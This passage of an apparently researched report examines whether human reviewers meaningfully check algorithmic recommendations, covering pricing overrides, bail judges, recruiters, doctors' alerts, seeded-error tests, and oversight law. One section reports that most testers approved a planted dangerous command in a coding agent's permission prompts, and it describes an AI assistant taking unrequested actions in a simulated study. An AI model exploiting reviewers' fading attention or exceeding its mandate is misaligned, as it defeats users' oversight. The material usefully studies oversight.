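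The researchers also estimated that if dealers made their usual adjustments to the optimized rates, profit would be 20.6 percent above its actual level, compared with 19.95 percent if the optimized rates were final. If these estimates are right, the dealers' overrides were valuable mainly because the lender's original rates were poor, and the same adjustments would add very little to better rates. Dealers might, however, adjust better rates differently.

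### The prices that nobody overrode

In an experiment like Zalando's, blocking overrides changes the price only of products that someone has overridden. With 1,000 products and 70 overrides, the company can learn a lot about those 70. The other 930 keep the software's price whichever group they are in. The measured effect of the overrides would be the same whether the software had mispriced 300 of those 930 or none.

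This is why the experiments can't show whether a high acceptance rate reflects rubber-stamping. Carla, the manager from the earlier example, noticed only a quarter of the wrong rents, but she would do very well in such a test. All 100 of her overrides replaced a wrong rent, so blocking them would cost the landlord money. The test would not detect the 300 wrong rents she accepted.

The car parts experiment has the same limit, because it measured the value of merchants' decisions to keep flagged parts but not of their decisions to let parts go. In the pharmacies, a price that a manager left alone was the price headquarters would have charged. The car loan study includes rates dealers accepted, and some of the estimated 20 percent could come from improving those. But it doesn't separate them from the rates dealers changed, and the whole figure depends on the model.

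To find the wrong recommendations it had accepted, a company would have to experiment on the accepted prices too. It could slightly raise or lower a random selection of them, much as the Midwestern grocer did with its shelf prices, and see whether profit improved. The experiment would show how much money the accepted errors cost, but not whether a manager who looked at those prices could have spotted the errors.

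## Comparisons of judges, recruiters and doctors who override

Zalando's experiments showed that some overrides made money and others lost it. But the results were grouped by the software's predictions, not by manager, so they don't show whether some managers were better at overriding than others. Studies of bail judges and recruiters compare individuals, while studies of doctors mostly have experts grade each override.

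### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

In one large American city, a judge decides after each arrest whether the defendant can go free until trial. An algorithm scores the defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. By law, the judge may consider only that risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyzes 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

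The judges accepted 82 percent of the recommendations. They detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

As with prices, part of the comparison is missing, because if a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. But the court runs day and night with judges working in rotation, so a defendant's judge depends largely on the time of the arrest. Judges therefore get a similar mix of defendants among those who arrive at similar times.

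Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released commit misconduct. Only the five jailed defendants' outcomes are unknown, so if the judge had released everyone, between 14 and 19 would have committed misconduct. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, roughly the same range applies to every 100 defendants a stricter judge sees, including the ones that judge jails.

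For all 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released, and extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for defendants with risk scores below various cutoffs to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred at different release rates if the algorithm had made the decisions.

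This let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared that group with the 80 percent who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky, but prefers to release more people, performs as well as the algorithm. Only a judge who ranks people differently can do better or worse.

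The method fails if some judges get riskier defendants than others. The researchers found that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges within shifts and time periods. The method also depends on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, their main result hardly changed. Without random assignment, the best and worst cases would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

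The comparison also assumes that the judges are trying to prevent the kinds of misconduct it counts. A judge who cared only about violent crime might look unskilled for failing to prevent missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What set the better judges apart

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random. A version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the 90 percent figure.

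The averages imply that the judges did worse than chance. Out of every 100 defendants, they released 83, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimated that releasing all 100 would have led to 14.7 cases of misconduct. The 17 people the judges jailed would therefore have added only one or two cases, a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 16 percent among those released. The 9 percent figure is very imprecise because a small error in the 14.7 estimate would change it a lot.

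Like Zalando's experiments, the comparison can't detect accepted errors, because the judge and the algorithm get the same outcome when they agree.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to study what made these judges different, so the researchers sorted judges by their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group includes every judge for whom this was below 90 percent, so some of its members probably did worse. As a group, though, they reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5 points.

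The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. A judge's experience, gender, race and political party didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among the several traits the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance.

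The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to other people's cases. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release the unrelated defendants they saw over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no significant change.

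The weaker judges also set money bail more often. Defendants who can't pay count as detained in the data, so some of these judges' mistakes may have been misjudgments of what defendants could afford.

Judges can also start accepting more recommendations without getting better results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before a competitive election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the recommendations about as often as before. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. A recommendation may make a decision less risky for the judge, perhaps because the judge can share the blame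 if it goes wrong.

### Recruiters who hired against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to call center work or data entry. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data collected after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 hiring managers.

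The main measure of success was how long people stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so departures were expensive. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25 percent, so it evidently contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a green or yellow applicant for a red one. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible to get the exception rate. For example, a manager with six green and four yellow applicants fills two jobs with one of each. The manager has passed over five greens for the yellow, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made twelve, so the exception rate is 5/12, or 42 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent.

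Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with stays about 6 percent shorter, even when managers at the same location chose from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

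Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimates imply that the test lengthened stays by about 45 percent where the exception rate was one standard deviation below average, but by only 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation above.

Unlike the court, these firms didn't assign applicants to managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would seem to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this was less likely.

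They also looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14 percent longer than the red applicant, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate was too noisy to mean much.

At the six firms that had data on output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Higher productivity might have been a reason for managers to accept hires who would leave sooner.

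Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that studies such as the hiring one treat a person's readiness to follow an algorithm as fixed, when it may depend on how often the person sees recommendations, how busy they are and how many mistakes they have noticed. The judges' behavior before elections supports this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behavior changes as they keep using it.

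Recruiters who overrode recommendations more often had worse results, but the bail study found no such link among judges. It covered only 62 judges, so it could have missed a modest link. Still, a company can't assume that the reviewer who overrides most often is its worst or its best.

### Doctors who override most warnings

Hospital software often warns doctors when they order a drug that looks dangerous for a patient. The warning is a recommendation to reconsider, and doctors override it by going ahead with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of warnings.

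In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether each override had been appropriate. One study covered intensive care patients in 2016 and 2017.

| Reason for the warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Interaction between drugs | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
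| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors overrode dose and kidney warnings about equally often, but their overrides of kidney warnings were twice as likely to be appropriate. They accepted nearly all the warnings about older patients, and most of their few overrides were mistakes.

Many of the warnings doctors override are bad. A later study, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, looked at 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions at a teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88 percent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended action in only 3.2 percent of cases. Half of the warnings concerned one combination of blood thinners.

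*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* reports that only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their warnings, so this share isn't typical of all warnings. But a doctor with perfect judgment would have overridden about 93 percent of the warnings in that sample. That doctor would be as careful as Ana, the property manager who caught every bad rent, but would be using much worse software.

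Doctors can dismiss most of the valid warnings even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In the intensive care study, they overrode 92 of every 100 interaction warnings and accepted 8. If 18 percent of the overrides were inappropriate, doctors wrongly dismissed about 17 warnings. Even if all 8 accepted warnings were valid, they heeded only 8 of about 25 valid warnings. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the overrides the experts graded were typical.

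Some overrides look bad even on average. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Doctors overrode 78 percent of the warnings, but only 29 percent of those overrides were appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues' table. Becker's Hospital Review reports that at another teaching hospital, only 2.2 percent of overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cautions that doctors who see many false alarms may come to dismiss warnings automatically, including valid ones.

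The experts' grades have limits too. Two graders in the same study usually agreed, but they were applying the same criteria, and those criteria differed between studies. Across the review, the share of overridden drug-interaction warnings that graders judged appropriate to override ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Some of that variation must come from differences in the warnings, but some probably comes from the grading.

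A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* concerns warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The screen offered only "continue" and "cancel," so the log would show an override whether a doctor continued and ordered a heart test or continued and ignored the warning.

### One rate for a whole team

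An overall rate can differ widely from the rates within the groups it covers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37 percent of the warnings overall, but only 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology.

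Rheumatologists may override warnings more often because more of their patients already take such painkillers, rather than because they are stubborn. In the study, doctors overrode 60 percent of the warnings for patients who had used these painkillers before, and only 4 percent of those for other patients. Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases, which is why the random assignment of judges is so useful.

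Acceptance rates also depend on the software's settings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent and reminders stopped 1 percent. The combined rate was 33 percent, which is not close to the rate for any of the three types.

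Even when the cases are similar, an average can lead a company to the wrong policy. Suppose ten pricing managers each make 100 overrides. Nine of them lose €5 per override, and the tenth gains €30. The ten together lose €1,500, so the company might abolish overrides. But it would gain €3,000 if it let only the tenth manager override.

Finding the tenth manager is hard. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases and 110 overrides each, which was still too few to measure most of them individually. A company could more safely compare groups of managers, or test a manager's apparent skill on a new set of products. Skill does seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for noise.

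### What carries over to prices

A retailer could copy the bail study by assigning products to pricing managers at random. The profits of a manager who accepted nearly every recommendation would then show roughly what the recommended prices would earn on all the managers' products, so that manager would be as useful as the lenient judge. The retailer should also account for how readily each manager discounts, as the bail study did for leniency. Otherwise it couldn't tell a manager who knows which products need a discount from one who discounts everything.

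Random assignment would work less well for apartments. The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so it mattered little which judge got which defendant. Property managers are useful partly because they have spent years at the same building. Moving them between buildings at random would make the comparison fairer but take away some of the knowledge it was supposed to measure.

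The judges also had one legal aim, and the researchers could see whether the people the judges released had committed misconduct. A pricing manager may have other aims, such as keeping a regular customer, that a few weeks of profit don't capture. The hiring study addressed a similar problem by measuring output as well as length of stay. The experts who graded doctors' overrides judged them by patient safety rather than profit.

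Price overrides are also harder to grade individually, because no record shows what the right rent was. An expert could still check whether the street outside was closed, as the manager said, and whether the software already had that information, but this would test only the manager's reason and not the price.

The rates can't be compared across these fields. A doctor can override a warning by carrying on with the order, while a property manager using RealPage has to write an explanation to reject a recommended rent. A doctor who overrides 90 percent of warnings and a manager who accepts 90 percent of rents may both be doing whatever takes the least effort.

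## Tests in which the recommendation is known to be wrong

A researcher can test whether a property manager checks recommended rents by including one that the researcher knows is wrong. If the software recommends $2,100, the researcher changes it to $2,900, and the manager accepts it, the manager has let an error through. The researcher can tell this without estimating what the apartment would have earned at another rent.

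A mistake planted like this is called a seeded error. A researcher could use seeded errors to distinguish between Ana, Ben and Carla, the three managers from the earlier example who all accept 90 percent of recommended rents. If the researcher planted 40 wrong rents for each of them, Ana would catch all 40, Carla about 10 and Ben about 4. The researcher would also have to count the sound rents each manager refused, because someone who refuses everything catches every error.

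Researchers can also vary the advice at random without making any of it clearly wrong. For example, two equally good models might recommend rents of $2,000 and $2,100 for the same apartment, and researchers could randomly choose which one the manager sees. If final rents averaged $90 higher when managers saw the higher figure, the recommendation would largely determine the rent. But this wouldn't prove that managers accept recommendations without scrutiny, since a manager could have good reason to follow either model.

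### One dangerous command

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer). In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running many of these commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate would be nearly the same whether or not users caught the dangerous ones. To measure how often users catch them, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped the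 command.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes the group and not any individual. It could mean that one tester in seven read every prompt carefully, or that every tester read about one prompt in seven.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about the same rate, they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones late in a session.

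Attention probably does fade as people answer one prompt after another, but the comparison may partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Wang and Baiocchi propose avoiding this problem by randomly assigning when people start getting an algorithm's help. The habituation effect is then the difference, at a given point in the work, between people who have had the help all along and people who are getting it for the first time.

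The testers also weren't risking their own code. Some may have assumed that a test environment would contain any damage, which would make approving the command less careless than it looks. Developers might read more carefully on their own projects, or less carefully when a deadline is close. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study while replacing these prompts with an automated check as the default for many users.

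### People check some things and not others

Claude Code also asks users to approve plans before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something changed, so this figure does not measure how often users catch wrong plans. But it does show that users who approve almost every command do not simply approve everything.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 61 percent of these careful reviewers also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 67 percent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

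Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such awareness). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and developers may not remember how closely they looked at a prompt.

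People can do much better when there are more errors to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Participants allowed or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked about 60 percent of those seven and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required.

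The catch rate varied a lot by action. 12 percent of participants blocked a phone call to confirm a flight, while 79 percent blocked a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Some people may have welcomed the phone call, which was an error only because nobody had asked for it.

Yan's participants may have caught more because errors were common, but they also saw only 18 prompts, with plain-language descriptions of what each action would do. Their job was easier than that of a developer approving the sixtieth command of the day.

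### Doctors using a failing AI

Software that works well for months can also start to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave its own classification of every recording, and participants were told it had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing.

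The researchers controlled the AI's verdicts so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent on the first ten to 58 percent on the last ten.

In the first block, the participants would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, which was 90 percent accurate. In later blocks they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its mistakes, but they did worse than doctors who judged the same recordings without its advice.

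There were only two possible answers, so we can use the doctors' accuracy to work out how often they accepted the advice. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, so an accuracy of 58 percent means they accepted it 42 percent of the time. In the first block, the acceptance rate must have been between 71 and 91 percent. Someone who saw only these rates could tell that the doctors had become much more skeptical, but not that all the advice they accepted in the last block was wrong.

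The doctors rejected individual verdicts that conflicted with what they heard, but most didn't realize that the AI was failing. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital monitoring the acceptance rate might have noticed the malfunction before most of the doctors did.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign of malfunction. This could have confused the participants and lowered their accuracy even without the bad advice. The blocks always came in the same order, so the participants might also have been tired by then. But half of them judged each recording once before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first judgments didn't decline significantly. Tiredness and mismatched pictures are therefore unlikely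 to explain most of the drop.

### Judging first

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a common proposal for making them think for themselves. A property manager who had to write down a rent before opening the software's list could compare the recommendation with that figure.

Judging first did not help in the heartbeat experiment, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52 percent of their final answers right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's verdict first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in one block could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first does harm.

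The participants may have doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial judgments over the experiment, although those judgments did not become less accurate. When the AI disagreed, they may have concluded that they had misheard. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy may have contributed.

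*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a different task. In an online experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the supposed AI system's output contradicted the statements.

Sixty-six percent of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first. The first group then saw the assessment too, and both groups had to confirm or change their answers. Many people in the first group abandoned their correct answers, so only 43 percent of the group were right in the end, compared with 34 percent of the other group. This difference was not statistically significant.

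Across both groups, 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, so the catch rate was 83 percent. Yet only 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium," perhaps because they didn't know whether to believe the witnesses or the machine.

### Large errors that look normal

With prices, we hope reviewers at least correct the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this with a numerical task in *Putting a human in the loop*. Participants in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national math test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favorite subject, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers knew the real results, so they didn't have to plant any errors.

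Of the 292 participants, 184 could change the prediction before submitting it. They changed 64 percent of the predictions with smaller errors and 60 percent of those with large errors (at least 26 points). Their changes averaged 11.3 points for the smaller errors and 9.6 points for the large ones. Even if every change to a large error had been in the right direction, the average remaining error would have been more than 16 points.

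Overall, these participants were 18.0 points off on average. Another group, who had to submit the predictions unchanged, were 17.4 points off, so the participants' review made the predictions slightly worse.

These reviewers accepted only 37 percent of the predictions and changed the rest, so they were not rubber-stamping in the everyday sense. But they were slightly more likely to accept a very bad prediction than a better one. They resemble Ben, who overrides rents at random, but they made changes far more often than he does.

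The reviewers may have been unable to recognize the large errors. They saw only the nine facts that the statistical model used, and a student with an unremarkable profile can still get an exceptional score. They also got no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't learn which kinds of predictions tended to be wrong. The result is a reason for caution about asking people to check a forecast when they have no information beyond what the model used. It is weaker evidence about people who do have such information, such as a property manager who knows that a train station has just opened.

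### Two scores for the same applicant

Participants in the experiments described so far had little at stake. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real decisions at a selective American university. In the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. Two models with similar overall accuracy had scored every applicant, and the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

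The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, so for these people the officers saw either the higher or the lower score at random. They admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Without the random assignment, the scores would have seemed to influence the officers much more. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, whichever model had produced the score. But the officers were reading the same applications the models had scored, so their decisions could match the scores without being influenced by them. Acceptance rates for recommended prices have the same problem, because people might have chosen similar prices on their own.

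The experiment rules out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. An increase of that size, from 4 to 5 percent, would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. So the scores didn't determine who got in, but they could have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

The result also does not show that the officers were good at catching errors, because neither model was known to be worse and no one could say which applicants the university should have admitted. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have ignored the scores, or may have used them but discounted small differences.

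### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

The table compares the tests in which people could accept or reject advice that researchers knew was wrong, including two from earlier in the report.

| Test | How much of the advice was wrong | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 86% |
| Skitka's flying task | 6% of instructions | 65% |
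| Used-car prices | 25% | 61% |
| Agudo and colleagues' third case | One case in three | 17% |
| Yan's simulated day | 39% of actions | 40% |
| Heartbeats, last block | 100% | 42% |

People tended to accept a larger share of the wrong advice in tests where it was rarer. This fits the idea that people stop looking for errors when they seldom find any. But the tests also differed in the task, the participants and how obvious the errors were, so the table can't show that rarity was the cause. An experiment could test whether it was by planting the same errors at different rates for similar reviewers.

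If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, a test with many planted errors will overstate how well they do in ordinary work. Anthropic's test avoids this problem by using a single command. But anyone who read that command would have seen that it was dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look plausible. Testers would presumably miss a subtle danger at least as often under the same conditions.

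A gradual failure like the one in the heartbeat experiment is realistic in a different way, because real software can deteriorate when its data change, and the errors then come close together. However, real software would rarely fall from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, or it might give people more time to compare their experiences.

Researchers can avoid inventing errors by randomly varying which good recommendation people receive, as in the admissions experiment. This is more realistic, but it measures whether people follow the advice, not whether they can tell when they shouldn't.

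### Would professional price setters do any better?

Researchers do not seem to have published any test in which they planted wrong prices among the recommendations that professional pricing staff review. The used-car experiment was also about prices, but its participants were not professionals and only judged whether asking prices were reasonable. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes a laboratory game in which participants set a firm's prices and could get an algorithm's recommendation and override it. But the algorithm was meant to maximize their profits, and the participants were not pricing real products for a living.

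Professional price setters have some advantages over the people in these tests. A property manager may know the building well and remember last month's rents, so a jump from $2,100 to $2,900 would stand out. The manager may also have to explain an empty apartment to the owner, whereas Anthropic's testers could forget the command once the session ended.

But pricing staff also review similar recommendations every day, often for years, and refusing one can take more work than accepting it. The decline within a single coding session may not continue at the same pace over months, since people rest and sometimes learn from mistakes. Repetition probably still has some effect on pricing staff.

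The admissions result is the most encouraging for professionals, but it may be the hardest to apply to pricing. The officers had to reach a decision from essays, grades and letters, and the score was only a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. An admissions officer who ignores the score still has to judge the applicant, but a category manager at Zalando who ignores a recommended price accepts it by default.

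A company could run a seeded test on its own staff by changing the price on the reviewer's screen without charging it to a customer. It would be hard to choose prices that are certain to be wrong. If someone enters a three-bedroom apartment as a studio, the resulting rent is wrong for a reason anyone can verify. Nobody can be equally sure that a rent is 8 percent too low, because that requires knowing what tenants would have paid. A seeded test could therefore measure how well staff catch bad data and misplaced decimal points, but it would reveal much less about ordinary mispricing.

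## Better indicators of meaningful human oversight

Several lawmakers and regulators have tried to define meaningful human oversight. Their definitions mostly concern decisions about a particular person, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan, but a company could use parts of them to check its own price reviewers.

### What official bodies ask for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. A company might try to get around this by having an employee approve every decision. But under guidelines from European data protection authorities, routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority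 and competence to change the result.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarizes what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of people who oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk. They should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop its output.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the software hasn't simply shaped. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, adds that they need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee can only make recommendations. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the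 government missed the deadline to respond and has made no commitments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the most detailed definition of meaningful human review. It defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output." The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced the output. People who receive an adverse decision can request this review, but companies have to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

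Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules under this law in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they apply to hiring. If a tool scores or ranks an applicant and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. An employer can't rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, but probably can if the manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples. The rules aren't final yet, and a court order has put enforcement on hold.

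### Why most prices fall outside these rules

Colorado's law covers software that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals. A higher price counts only if it is likely to limit someone's access to something like housing or insurance. RealPage's recommended rent for all the one-bedroom apartments in a building isn't a decision about a particular tenant, so it would normally fall outside the law.

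It can include a security deposit. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a landlord who charges an applicant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software rated their risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

California's rules, which also take effect in January 2027, are narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover decisions to provide or deny services such as housing and credit, and only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a company's reviewer can interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In Europe, the AI Act's original list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance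 for individuals, but not pricing apartments, hotel rooms or clothes. The GDPR's protections apply to decisions about individuals, so a price that is the same for every customer would rarely qualify.

These criteria mostly describe what a reviewer needs to do the job. A property manager could have the training, the files, an hour for each rent and full authority to change it, and still miss most of the bad rents. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight, which argued that such policies often assume abilities that the evidence suggests people don't reliably have. Gaube and colleagues would instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To do that, a company has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

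### Auditing accepted recommendations

Suppose a company's software recommends 10,000 prices a month and its reviewers accept 9,200. The company picks 300 of the accepted prices at random and asks an experienced colleague to investigate each one properly. The colleague finds that 12, or 4 percent, were wrong. If that rate holds for all 9,200, the reviewers accepted about 370 wrong recommendations. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 210 to 630.

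The company also investigates the 800 overrides and finds that 500 of the original recommendations were wrong.

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 8,830 | about 370 | 9,200 |
| Overridden | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | about 9,130 | about 870 | 10,000 |

The reviewers therefore caught about 500 of 870 errors, or about 58 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 70 percent because the number of accepted errors is uncertain. The reviewers also overrode about 3 percent of the correct recommendations.

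Investigating the 300 accepted cases would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Halving the width of the range would require about four times as many cases. A much smaller audit would be quicker but could be falsely reassuring. If the company checked only 30 accepted prices and found nothing wrong, there could still be close to 900 accepted errors that month.

The auditor's own mistakes affect the estimates a lot when errors are uncommon. If the auditor wrongly marks 2 percent of sound prices as errors, about 6 of the 12 apparent errors are false alarms. Excluding them lowers the estimate of accepted errors to about 190 and raises the catch rate to 73 percent. An auditor who overlooks errors would make the reviewers look better than they are.

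A company can skew an audit in its favor by choosing a lenient auditor or by counting only extreme mispricing as an error. It should therefore define an error before drawing the sample, and draw the sample after the reviewers have finished. The auditor should estimate each price before seeing the one the reviewer accepted. Even then, an audit will miss a lot of ordinary mispricing, which is easier to find by randomly varying accepted prices.

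### Planting errors as a second check

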